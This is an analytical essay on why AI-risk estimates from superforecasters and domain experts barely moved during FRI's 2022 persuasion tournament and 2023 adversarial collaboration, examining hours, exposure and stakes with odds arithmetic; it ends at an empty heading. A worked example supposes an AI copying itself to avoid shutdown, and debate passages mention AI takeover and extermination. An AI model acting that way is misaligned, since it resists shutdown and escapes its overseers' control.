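# Whether Too Little Engagement or Too Little at Stake Explains Why AI Risk Estimates Barely Move

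## The stalled exchanges and three explanations for them

No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers can't calculate the chance of one from past cases and have to ask people for their judgment. They have mostly asked specialists in AI risk and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of top accuracy on short-run forecasting questions. Superforecasters know how to put numbers on uncertain events, though mostly events no more than a year or two away. The two groups give very different estimates. In 2022 and again in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to elicit and score forecasts, brought members of both groups together to find out whether argument would narrow the gap.

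Discussion mostly didn't change the estimates. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, and at its end the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, against 3% for the median AI expert. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially moved the other in four months of discussion. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller and more intensive project on AI alone. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree settle on procedures or tests meant to narrow the dispute. A skeptic group and a concerned group, each of eleven people, argued for eight weeks about the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover.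 Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the skeptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%, and that several people who changed their estimates credited outside events rather than the discussion.

This seems odd, because each participant spent weeks or months among informed people whose estimates were many times higher or lower, which is some reason to doubt one's own. Critics offered three simple explanations: the participants spent too few hours, they had absorbed too little of the opposing case, or they had too little at stake on a question that nobody can check for decades. If one of these is right, the stalemate resulted from how FRI ran the exchanges, and a better exchange would bring the estimates together. Otherwise, the disagreement has a cause that is harder to remove.

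### Hours, exposure and understanding

Some of the complaints about engagement came from participants in the tournament. Peter McCluskey, who worried about AI more than most other superforecasters there, thought the organisers had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. Damien Laird wrote in a March 2023 post-mortem that team engagement seemed to fall off as the tournament went on, with fewer comments and chat messages. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten in July 2023 that many participants "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before", and that a couple of months of back and forth in the middle of a dozen other questions was probably too little even for a smart person.

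Alexander's sentence contains two complaints, and a third usually accompanies them. Hours are the time a participant puts in. Exposure is how much of the opposing case the participant encounters, and how good a version of it. Understanding is whether the participant can reconstruct the case and reason with it. A person can have plenty of one and little of another. The median skeptic in the 2023 project worked 80 hours, but that included background reading and writing forecasts. The scheduled one-to-one calls with a member of the other side, about an hour every two weeks, added up to roughly four hours. Most of the other discussion took place on an online forum. Someone could also work on AI risk for years and hardly ever talk to a thoughtful skeptic. Rosenberg and colleagues report that some readers of the tournament's results suspected this was the experts' problem.

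If too little time explains why estimates barely moved, they should move more when organisers give participants more hours, and the tournament left room to do that. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, described the tournament as an exercise that would take experts 50 hours. A participant who spread that time evenly over the 59 questions would have spent about 50 minutes on each. The organisers also didn't require anyone to spend a set amount of time trying to resolve a disagreement. It would count against this explanation if people given much longer on a single topic still didn't change their estimates.

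Anyone who blames too little engagement can always ask for more time. Karger said the 2023 participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each, and that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought them to agree. That is fair, but nobody has tried 1,000 hours, so we wouldn't expect evidence either way. Still, defenders of this explanation should say how many hours are needed, or at least how much estimates should move with added time. If going from 30 hours to 80 produces no visible movement, the hope for 1,000 has to rest on something else, perhaps a threshold below which people only rehearse what they already think. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists as an open question whether more time, more background research and meetings in person would do better.

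The exposure explanation instead predicts that newcomers should move most, because people who have already heard the arguments have presumably adjusted for them. McCluskey describes one case that fits. A participant thought it a big mystery how an AI could ever understand causality, but could imagine the problem being solvable after McCluskey pointed them to Judea Pearl's work on the subject. McCluskey guessed, though, that the participant had other doubts that never came up. He also admitted that in 2022 he was unprepared to explain why he thought people underrated AI, and he had not noticed anyone in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. So a defender of the exposure explanation may argue that the skeptics heard only a weak version of the arguments.

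It would be strong evidence against this explanation if newcomers heard the case from its best advocates and still did not change their estimates, or if veterans changed theirs as much as newcomers did. The explanation also predicts that the experts should have lowered their estimates if they had spent their time among people who agreed with them, because the skeptics' case would have been new to them.

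If misunderstanding holds the sides apart, neither should be able to state the other's case well. FRI asked the 2023 participants for the best three arguments on each side, and Rosenberg and colleagues judged that each group's summary mostly matched what the other group would have said. They allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach. Estimating the other side's forecasts is harder than listing its arguments, and Karger and colleagues found that strong AI-risk proponents in the 2022 tournament overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. People can apparently know skeptics' reasons without knowing how skeptical they are. But the two findings come from different projects, so the contrast between them does not deserve much weight.

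### Too little at stake

The stakes explanation has two versions, which lead to different predictions. Alexander took the blunter one from readers on his blog's subreddit, who pointed out that you can't be paid, congratulated or given a trophy if humanity goes extinct. Forecasters who can be rewarded only if humanity survives have a motive to lower their estimates. This might explain why the superforecasters' estimates were low, but not why the experts' stayed high. To explain that, Alexander's readers needed a second motive, such as the prestige that domain experts might be subconsciously seeking.

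Alexander himself did not believe it. He pointed out that most of the tournament's money went to arguments that persuaded other participants, forecasts of intermediate events, and correct guesses about what other people would guess. For the rest, FRI was asking people with good track records for their honest impressions, and he thought one has to trust such people at some point. He ended by calling the disagreement real and strong, though people tend to cite him for the opposite view.

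The organisers offer the other version. Months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, wrote that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, in part because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The 2025 journal paper on the tournament's results uses this to explain the stalemate. It suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely as the risk of embarrassing feedback receded. On this account, the cause is the lack of any prospect of being proved wrong, and money hardly matters. Both sides should then drift toward the view they already favour, but only on questions about the distant future.

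Karger and colleagues have some evidence for this. Strong AI-risk proponents made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. However, sincere forecasters could produce the same pattern. Someone who believes AI progress is accelerating will agree with everyone else about next year and disagree sharply about 2100, because an exponential looks flat near the start. Karger made this point to Rodriguez and Harris when he explained why short-run questions might not distinguish the two camps.

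A cleaner test would compare questions. If stakes matter, people should work harder and move more on paid questions that resolve soon than on unpaid questions that resolve in 2100. If they move just as little when a payment is only a year away, that would count against the stakes explanation. The tournament allowed a rough version of this comparison. FRI held money in escrow for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 on the short-run forecasts, but paid nothing for the accuracy of people's own estimates for 2100, since hardly anybody cares about ten dollars that far off. Karger reported very little convergence on the short-run questions too, but this is weak evidence against the stakes explanation because the two sides often agreed on those questions from the start.

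Other explanations are possible. Both sides may be reasoning well from different starting assumptions, or loyalty to their own group may be keeping them from changing their estimates.

### When people choose how much to engage

Checking whether the people who put in the most time moved the most is a weaker test of the engagement explanations than it seems, because how open people are to changing their minds can affect both. Suppose half the members of a group arrive with an open mind and the other half settled the matter years ago. The open half enjoy the debate, spend 60 hours on it and move by five percentage points. The settled half spend ten hours on it and do not move. Hours and movement are perfectly correlated, but the settled half would not have moved after 60 hours either. The bias can also run the other way. Committed advocates may put in the most time because they came to persuade,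 which would hide a real effect of hours on everyone else.

The AI exchanges involved plenty of self-selection. FRI paid the 2023 participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week and let them choose their hours within a range, and some kept working unpaid. The median was 80 hours for the skeptics and 31 for the concerned group. FRI's researchers noticed that the skeptics also met deadlines more often and answered email more readily, and wondered whether they were more conscientious. Conscientiousness could affect both how long people work and how readily they change their estimates. Some people selected themselves out before the work began. Karger recalled three superforecasters who turned down the tournament because they thought the experts were just wrong, and who would rather do crossword puzzles.

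The remedy is to assign participants different amounts of engagement, ideally at random, and compare those who got more with those who got less. Failing that, organisers can raise the amount for everybody, which is roughly what FRI did between 2022 and 2023. This is better than a correlation among volunteers, but it leaves no comparison group, so the effect of outside events gets mixed up with the effect of the arguments. The 2023 project began just after OpenAI released GPT-4, and regulators and the public were starting to respond while it ran.

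### Odds, Bayes factors, scores and resolution

Someone who goes from 0.1% to 0.2% has moved only a tenth of a percentage point but has doubled the estimate, so odds measure the change better than percentage points do. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 20% chance is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or odds of 1 to 4. A Bayes factor is the number by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds. It equals the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

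If evaluators caught an AI system copying itself to avoid a shutdown, and everyone thought this was twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't, the Bayes factor would be 2. A concerned participant at 25% has odds of 1 to 3, which would become 2 to 3, or 40%. A skeptic at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999, which would become 2 to 999, or about 0.2%. The same evidence would raise the concerned participant's estimate by 15 percentage points and the skeptic's by about 0.1 points.

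The concerned participant's odds were 333 times the skeptic's both before and after the incident. Evidence that both sides interpret the same way leaves that ratio unchanged. To raise the skeptic to 25% without moving the concerned participant, evidence would need a combined Bayes factor of 333 for the skeptic. The engagement explanations therefore amount to the claim that one side has already updated on evidence with large Bayes factors that the other side has not heard about or has not had time to take seriously.

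A prior is the probability a person assigns before seeing the evidence. Robert Aumann proved that rational Bayesian agents cannot disagree if they have identical priors and common knowledge of each other's rationality and current estimates. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper on how groups should act when their members judge differently, treats the assumption of identical priors as problematic in practice. If their priors differ, two careful people can talk for months and still disagree as much as they did at the start.

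Paying for accuracy needs a formula. A proper scoring rule is a payment or scoring formula under which reporting one's true probability is the best policy. The best known is the Brier score: take the forecast probability, subtract 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the result. Lower is better. Say you believe that rain tomorrow has a 70% chance. If you report 70%, you score 0.09 when it rains and 0.49 when it doesn't, which by your own lights averages 0.21. If you exaggerate and report 100%, you score 0 or 1 and average 0.30. If you hedge at 50%, you get 0.25 whatever happens. No other report beats 0.21. (Some tournaments add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every score.)

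The Brier score also supports Alexander's argument that, with numbers this low, it was hardly worth anyone's while to optimise an answer for extra money or credibility. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecast of 0.4% scores 0.000016 and a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009, a difference of less than a thousandth of the scale. The difference is much larger for the 2023 groups, where a forecast of 25% would score 0.0625 and one of 0.1% almost zero, so the concerned side there would have something to lose.

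All of this depends on questions resolving, meaning that their answers become known and forecasts can be scored. The question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 can't resolve as "no" until 2100, and if the answer is "yes", nobody will be left to score the forecasts. The tournament also included questions with nearer dates, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. On those questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall, so neither side can yet cite its score as a reason for the other to change its estimates.

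## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From the start, the organisers wanted participants to persuade each other. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier tournaments identified the first superforecasters, led the research team. On the sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the team announced that it would bring together subject-matter experts and superforecasters to compete on accuracy and on how persuasive their reasons were. The questions covered AI, biological risks, climate change and nuclear war, over periods from under three years to more than thirty.

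*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports on 169 participants, made up of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts: 32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. (Some summaries swap the two totals, but the experts by field add up to 80.) The organisers contacted research labs, university departments and organisations working on existential risk, advertised on blogs and Twitter, and chose the most expert of hundreds of applicants.

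In a survey, 44% of the experts said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a common worry, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many experts had therefore probably heard the case for worrying about AI often before June 2022, while many superforecasters had not. If new arguments change people's estimates, the superforecasters should have changed theirs the most.

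Participants went through four stages, first forecasting alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts and discussed the questions in writing. In the third stage, the organisers combined teams so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other. In the fourth, participants could read another team's work before settling their final forecasts, which closed on 31 October. One participant recalled that by the time the two groups met, everyone had been taking part for months, and the organisers no longer required forum activity as they had in the first team stage.

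### The estimates for AI

Participants in the tournament forecast the risk of two kinds of disaster. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years. Extinction meant that the population fell below 5,000, which is much harder to bring about because survivors on a few remote islands could prevent it.

| Median estimate by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio of odds |
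|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6.3 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8.1 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.5 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6.3 |

The last column divides the experts' odds by the superforecasters' odds. The median superforecaster would have needed arguments with a combined Bayes factor of about 8 to reach the AI experts' median for extinction. That is a large update, but far smaller than the factor of 333 between estimates of 25% and 0.1%, roughly the gap between the 2023 groups. If a better exchange could close any of these gaps, this one should have been easier to close.

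The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the two groups as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the ratio between the groups' estimates is almost the same for both risks. Commenters on the announcement quoted median estimates for extinction from nuclear war of 0.55% for the domain experts and 0.074% for the superforecasters, a more than sevenfold difference. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks.

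The superforecasters also gave a much lower number than the experts for nuclear war, which everybody has heard of, so not having heard the arguments about AI does not easily explain the pattern. Different general beliefs about how fragile the world is would explain both gaps. But so would the experts' habit of spending time with other people who study extinction, so the pattern does not rule out an effect of broader exposure.

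Estimates this small may also depend a lot on how the question is asked. FRI found that members of the public gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower when it asked about extinction in odds rather than percentages. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, guessed that the effect was smaller in the tournament because superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities and most experts already had considered views. If most experts did have considered views, that might also explain why discussion changed their estimates so little.

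### How much each person put in

The 50 hours Karger mentioned in his interview with Rodriguez is how long he expected the exercise to take an expert. Neither the announcement nor the abstract of the 2025 journal article gives the hours people actually worked, the number of comments they posted or how often they revised their AI forecasts. According to the abstract of the full report, participants exchanged "millions of words and thousands of forecasts", which is only a rough measure of volume.

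The millions of words that participants wrote may amount to little engagement with each question. If the total was three million, each participant wrote an average of about 18,000 words over four months, or about 300 on each of the 59 questions. Some of those words must have been about subjects other than AI, such as carbon capture. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers counted 172 questions, presumably because they treated each date or outcome as a separate question. On that count, someone who spent 50 hours and answered everything would have had about 17 minutes for each question.

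McCluskey recalled, in a passage Alexander quoted on Astral Codex Ten, that the organisers asked participants to focus on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. A participant who stuck to 15 and worked for 50 hours would have had only a little over three hours for each. One participant commented on the announcement that, according to an old note, a single initial forecast about pandemics had taken about 90 minutes. At that speed, a first pass through 15 questions would take more than 22 of the 50 hours, before anyone had replied.

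The same participant remembered often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the question and had to rely on their own notes. Other people's notes were often hasty and took effort to read. Most of the dozen team members were anonymous, and the participant never came close to connecting with any of them. They thought teams of three to five would have been more engaging, and that they would have worked harder to understand vague notes if experts had stuck to the questions they knew about.

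Another commenter on the announcement cited dropout rates of 19% for the superforecasters and 51% for the experts. This commenter suspected that joining such a tournament was a stranger choice for an expert than for a superforecaster, so the experts who joined would be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI might kill everyone. They proposed giving all participants a personality test to check, but nobody seems to have done so. The idea is speculative, but the dropout matters even if it is wrong. If the experts who were least worried about AI had also been the most bored and left first, the median among the remaining experts would have risen without anyone changing their mind. Departures could also hide real persuasion. When half of a group may have left, changes in its median are a poor guide to how much its members updated.

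FRI compared more active participants with less active ones, at least informally, and reported that few minds changed even among the most active, despite the money on offer for persuading others. This is the closest thing in the tournament to a test of whether spending more hours changes people's estimates, and it counts somewhat against that idea. But participants chose how active to be, and some of the most active may have spread their extra time across all 59 questions, leaving little for AI.

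### What participants remembered

The participants who have written about the tournament mostly agree that it dragged. Laird noticed activity in his team falling off, and he also objected to the format. He had often had conversations in which both people learned something and changed their beliefs, but he doubted that any had taken place in a thread of comments posted hours or days apart. Throughout the tournament he wanted to set up calls to examine people's assumptions, though he granted that calls would have been hard to organise and much harder for the researchers to analyse than comments.

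Some participants criticised the other forecasters more than the format. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one person whom the organisers had apparently counted as a superforecaster denied being one, and said the discussion in their group was barely better than that of ordinary internet users. According to this commenter, only about a third of the group took part, and one member believed humanity could go extinct only if God decided to end the world. Another commenter remembered forecasters who rated an event more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. A third also saw baffling answers and concluded that the organisers had not been very strict in choosing superforecasters. But another participant thought most of the best discussions came in the later stages, which the others may have missed if they had stopped paying attention by then.

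These comments are a handful of volunteers' recollections, and people with grievances are more likely to comment. They agree that participation was low, which FRI's dropout rates make believable, but they are much weaker evidence about why the estimates stayed apart. The participant who first blamed fading effort and incentives later clarified that other reasons were stronger. He mentioned biases that led experts to overrate the risks and superforecasters to underrate them, and wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged what he called tribal stubbornness.

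McCluskey's account is the most detailed on the AI questions. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with, and he considered them more competent than news pundits or politicians, but maybe not by much. He encountered only a small fraction of the participants, though, and FRI describes the whole sample as including well-published AI researchers from top academic and industrial labs. Both accounts could be right, because if the AI specialists dropped out at the same rate as the other experts, about half would have left and the rest would have been spread thinly across the teams.

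The skeptics McCluskey met had a reasonable argument. Earlier technologies such as the internet had done less for economic growth than enthusiasts predicted, so the skeptics presumed that whoever predicts the biggest effects from a new technology is usually wrong. McCluskey could see how someone who followed AI through headlines would have seen 75 years of hype in which success always seemed about 30 years off. He thought the industry had recently switched from overstating its progress to understating it, but he had spent so long among people who took this for granted that he had no argument ready. He wanted to measure what fraction of human cognition the most general AI system had superseded. His impression was that it had risen from under 1% to around 10% in a decade, but he couldn't support this with solid evidence.

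This fits the exposure explanation better than the hours explanation. The superforecasters on McCluskey's team heard that he disagreed with them but not an argument that could have changed their minds, because he did not yet have one. By 2023 he could cite the effort OpenAI was putting into suppressing dangerous abilities in its models, such as giving out napalm recipes, as a sign of how capable they had become. Another fifty hours in the summer of 2022 would not have given him that evidence. He also thought the discussion reached drastically diminishing returns after a couple of weeks, though the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. If he is right, the participants had enough time, and the problem was the discussion itself.

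McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. Those views don't seem to explain all of the disagreement over extinction. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was then 1%, a third of the AI experts' median without that assumption.

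### Alexander's reading

Alexander took McCluskey's testimony seriously but still concluded that the disagreement was real. He doubted that the forecasters were stupid, because both groups did well on questions where they could learn from the past. Both mostly extrapolated from the record to predict how many health emergencies the World Health Organization would declare, for instance, and gave similar answers. They disagreed about events that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war or an AI catastrophe.

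Alexander also considered whether the forecasts were out of date, since the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later. He calculated that a similar rise would bring the tournament's superforecasters to about 5%. But when FRI went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, they mostly did not want to change their answers. This is some evidence that their views were firm, but it only tests their response to the news, not whether a better argument would have changed their minds.

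Alexander's conclusion is hard to reconcile with his own complaint that a couple of months of distracted discussion was probably too little. If it was too little, the fact that nobody changed their mind in those months does not show that the disagreement would survive a proper discussion. Even if he is right that neither bad incentives nor stupidity produced the gap, a better exchange might still narrow it.

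His own reaction is evidence about the effect of exposure to opposing arguments. He had put the chance of AI extinction at 33%, and after thinking about the tournament he lowered it to between 20% and 25%. He felt tempted to defer to the forecasters when he thought of them as anonymous experts with good records, but less so after he read McCluskey's account of their arguments and found them bad. He is one person, reading one side's account of the other. But the exposure explanation usually assumes that hearing the opposing arguments moves people toward them, and if those arguments are weaker than people imagined, hearing them may return people to their original views.

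### Bayesians and people looking for confirmation

The journal article by Karger and colleagues compares two models of the participants. If they are Bayesian agents who methodically weigh faint clues about the distant future, the result is puzzling, because the other side's forecasts are themselves clues. Karger and colleagues find the result less puzzling if the participants are boundedly rational, meaning that they reason with limited time and attention and take shortcuts, such as seeking confirmation of their views when they won't soon face an embarrassing score.

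On the first picture, the results are compatible with superforecasters who listened to the AI experts and gave them a little weight. If a superforecaster at 0.38% gave the experts' judgment the same weight as their own, averaging the log odds of the two medians would move them to about 1.1%. Giving the experts only a tenth of the weight would move them to about 0.47%. Few people would notice a change that small in a group's median, and it would still count as minimal convergence. The results do rule out superforecasters who started treating the experts as equals after they met.

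Participants knew roughly what worried experts thought before they met any. The background material for the AI question listed seven earlier estimates and surveys, four of which gave exactly 5%. A superforecaster who wanted to defer a little could have done so in the first forecast, made alone, and then had no reason to move again when an expert on the forum repeated the same number. This would count as no updating in the tournament. A Bayesian also has good reason to discount the experts' worry, because people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to become specialists in its dangers. The experts could reply that the superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolve within a couple of years, which is little evidence of how well they can forecast 2100.

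Karger and colleagues' evidence for the second picture concerns only the participants most worried about AI, who made extreme long-run forecasts and overestimated other people's. The overestimates fit that picture, because someone who mostly looks for supporting evidence will find the conclusion obvious and expect others to share it. But someone in a community where 10% is an ordinary estimate will also overestimate what outsiders think, however fairly they weigh evidence. The superforecasters barely moved either, and neither finding helps explain why.

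The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research papers, reviewed the working paper and later used an AI model to compare it with the journal version. According to that comparison, the published article did not add the further statistical metrics and inference that the reviewers had requested. These would help show whether "Few minds were changed, even among the most active" describes a precise estimate near zero or a sample too noisy to detect a moderate effect of activity.

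### What the tournament can show about hours

FRI did not assign anyone to spend more or less time on AI, so comparing more active participants with less active ones reveals little about the effect of time spent. Even a participant who spread 50 hours over the questions spent only between 50 minutes and a few hours on AI extinction, some of it reading and writing alone. Someone who thinks estimates barely moved because participants engaged too little can therefore accept everything FRI reported and reply that nobody had tried serious engagement yet.

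The tournament does count against the more optimistic claim that informed people will converge if they see each other's forecasts, write down their reasons and have some money riding on being persuasive. Participants had all of that for months, and their forecasts stayed about a factor of 8 apart. The tournament also counts a little against the idea that more time or activity would have helped, since the most active participants moved no more than is consistent with FRI's report that few minds changed, and McCluskey thought the useful part was over within weeks.

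FRI could have learned more at little extra cost by choosing some teams at random and giving them only the AI questions. Those teams would have had perhaps ten times as long on the subject, with the same people, forum and news. If estimates had moved closer together in those teams but not in the others, that would have supported the explanation that forecasters spent too few hours on AI. Morris, writing with FRI about its plans, listed another round of the tournament among five topics for future research and acknowledged that the first had left many questions unanswered. FRI next ran the smaller 2023 project on AI alone.

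## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

FRI designed its 2023 project partly to answer critics of the tournament. The project covered only AI, and FRI staff moderated calls and forum threads to keep the two sides talking. If estimates barely moved in 2022 because participants were rushed and distracted, they should have moved more in 2023.

The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues counted a collapse as one only if the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or the population below one million, for at least a million years. A plague that killed 95% of people would not count if the 400 million survivors rebuilt. So a participant could expect AI to do terrible damage and still give a low estimate.

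### Who took part

The skeptic group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All eleven had taken part in the 2022 tournament, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and had impressed FRI or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to collaborate. Anyone who had ended the tournament above 1% was ineligible, so FRI was trying a second round of argument on people whom the first had not persuaded. The group's opening median was 0.10%, about a quarter of the 0.38% that the median superforecaster gave in 2022, even though the new question covered collapse as well as extinction. FRI seems to have ended up with people more doubtful than the typical superforecaster, which makes it a little less surprising that they didn't move.

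For the concerned group, FRI wanted people who would put the risk above 10% and could explain why. It started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the project and spends heavily on reducing AI risk. It then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists at research organisations such as Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several of the people it chose had good public records on short-run forecasting questions.

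This partly answers McCluskey's complaint about the experts in the tournament. The funder's role makes the test fairer here, though it might look like a conflict of interest. People who wanted others to take AI risk seriously helped choose the advocates, so it is harder to argue that the skeptics heard a weak version of the case.

### What the hours went on

FRI asked participants for three to ten hours a week, or 24 to 80 over the whole project. The skeptics' median was 80 hours, so at least six of the eleven reached the paid limit. The concerned group's median was 31, close to the minimum. Individual totals ranged from 25 to 100 hours.

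Little of this time went on the fortnightly calls, in which two participants had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls and left a few unmoderated. Four calls take up 5% of 80 hours and 13% of 31 hours. Participants also made short forecasts on 33 possible cruxes, at a suggested ten minutes each, and longer forecasts on four questions, at about an hour each. These forecasts add up to another nine and a half hours. A concerned participant who worked 31 hours and kept to those times had about 17 hours left for the forum and everything else.

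Laird had wanted calls like these in 2022. Rosenberg and colleagues gave every participant an alias and printed part of a call between Wesley, from the concerned group, and Blake, a skeptic. Wesley compared humanity to a driver who can't brake and whose engine keeps getting more powerful. The driver hasn't crashed yet, but Wesley expected a crash and couldn't say exactly how it would happen. Blake partly accepted the comparison, but answered that predicting extinction by 2100 means predicting a crash within a particular tenth of a mile, and found it suspicious that the dangerous stretch matched a human lifetime.

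Wesley then asked about a disaster far short of extinction. Blake put the probability at 1.5%, compared with 0.1% for extinction. Wesley took this to mean that they disagreed mostly about how soon a sufficiently capable AI would arrive, rather than how hard people are to kill. Blake thought it was a mix of both. The moderator soon warned that they were almost out of time. In an hour, they had worked out roughly where they disagreed but had barely discussed who was right.

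On the forum, moderators opened threads on the main points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when the tone turned combative. In one thread, Flint, a skeptic, argued that an AI would hardly think it worth the effort to exterminate us. Pascal, from the concerned group, asked whether Flint would think differently if it took less than 0.1% of the AI's resources, and Flint said yes. Claire, another skeptic, said that people mostly leave ants alone, but might not if getting rid of every ant took as little effort. Within a week, the discussion had moved from an AI's motives to how much power AI would eventually control, which Pascal concluded was a key question.

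### How far the estimates moved

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The skeptics did not move in a consistent direction. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one more raised an estimate only to correct a typo. Their median rose slightly, while their mean fell further from the concerned group's. Neither change deserves much weight, because there were only eleven skeptics. The highest estimate fell from 3% to 2%, and a one-point drop by one person lowers the mean by 0.09 points, which is more than its whole change. The median is just the sixth-highest estimate. The lowest estimate rose from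 one in a billion to one in a million, which hardly affected either average, but this may have been the typo correction.

In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. If each had been as likely to go up as down, all six would have gone down only one time in 64, so the fall was probably not random drift. The exposure explanation also predicts a fall among people who have spent their time with others who agree with them. But all six were reading the same news, and three of them said the news changed their minds.

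Of those three, one went from 60% to 30%, partly because a shift in public opinion had made it more likely that the world would slow down AI research. Another went from 25% to 20% because relevant people had taken the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about what regulators would do and concluding that at least the United States and the European Union were somewhat likely to pass rules that meaningfully reduced the risk.

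This last update is hard to classify, because the participant admitted that regulation had not really been part of their original model. Skeptics argued repeatedly during the project that people would respond to dangerous AI and that forecasts should account for this. The discussion may have led the participant to consider regulation, and the news may then have made the idea more convincing.

Of the remaining three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and the third gave no reason. The second change may reflect the definition of existential catastrophe more than the danger, since an AI that seized control and kept everyone alive would not count as one. Only the update about other species looks clearly like a fact or an argument changing somebody's estimate of the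 risk, and it could have come from private reading.

People's accounts of why they changed their minds are not very reliable. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that concerned participants often did not expect particular policies to change their estimates much, yet a few of them lowered their estimates substantially when policymakers started paying attention. People who are bad at predicting how their estimates will change may also be bad at explaining the changes afterwards.

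### The gap in odds

At the start, the concerned group's median odds were 333 times the skeptics'. By the end, the concerned group's odds had fallen by a factor of 1.33, to 0.25, and the skeptics' had risen by a factor of 1.2, to 0.0012. Together these changes reduced the ratio by a factor of 1.6, to 208.

We can measure how much of the gap closed on a logarithmic scale, where evidence with a given Bayes factor moves a person the same distance from any starting point. On this scale, the gap shrank by 8%, from 5.81 (the natural logarithm of 333) to 5.34 (that of 208). In percentage points, it shrank by 20%, from 24.9 to 19.9.

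The two figures differ because almost all of the movement in percentage points comes from the fall in the concerned group's estimate. The skeptics account for only 0.02 of the 5.02 points, but for about two-fifths of the movement in log odds. Percentage points may be the right measure for someone who has to plan around an average of the two groups, but they measure persuasion poorly, because a skeptic at 0.1% could double their estimate and hardly affect the total.

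Log odds also give a rough idea of how much each side deferred to the other. The concerned group moved as if its members had given 5% of the weight to the skeptics' median and 95% to their own. The skeptics moved as if they had given 3% of the weight to the concerned group's median. If the news explains all of the concerned group's fall, the discussion can explain only the skeptics' movement, which closed 3% of the gap.

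Changing the question narrowed the gap much more than eight weeks of discussion did. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the concerned median was 32% and the skeptic median 1%, so the odds differed by a factor of about 47. When FRI asked about a broad set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%, and the odds differed by a factor of only 1.6. A commenter on FRI's summary of the project, whose estimates were otherwise close to the concerned group's, found the focus on extinction confusing and possibly misleading. They thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

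Many of the skeptics took the danger seriously too. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Some skeptics may have come to see AI as more dangerous during the project but spread the extra danger over later centuries, so their estimates for 2100 would hardly show it. Nobody can check this, because the thousand-year survey grew out of a participant's suggestion during the project and there is no matching survey from the first week.

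### Why nobody can extrapolate from the hours

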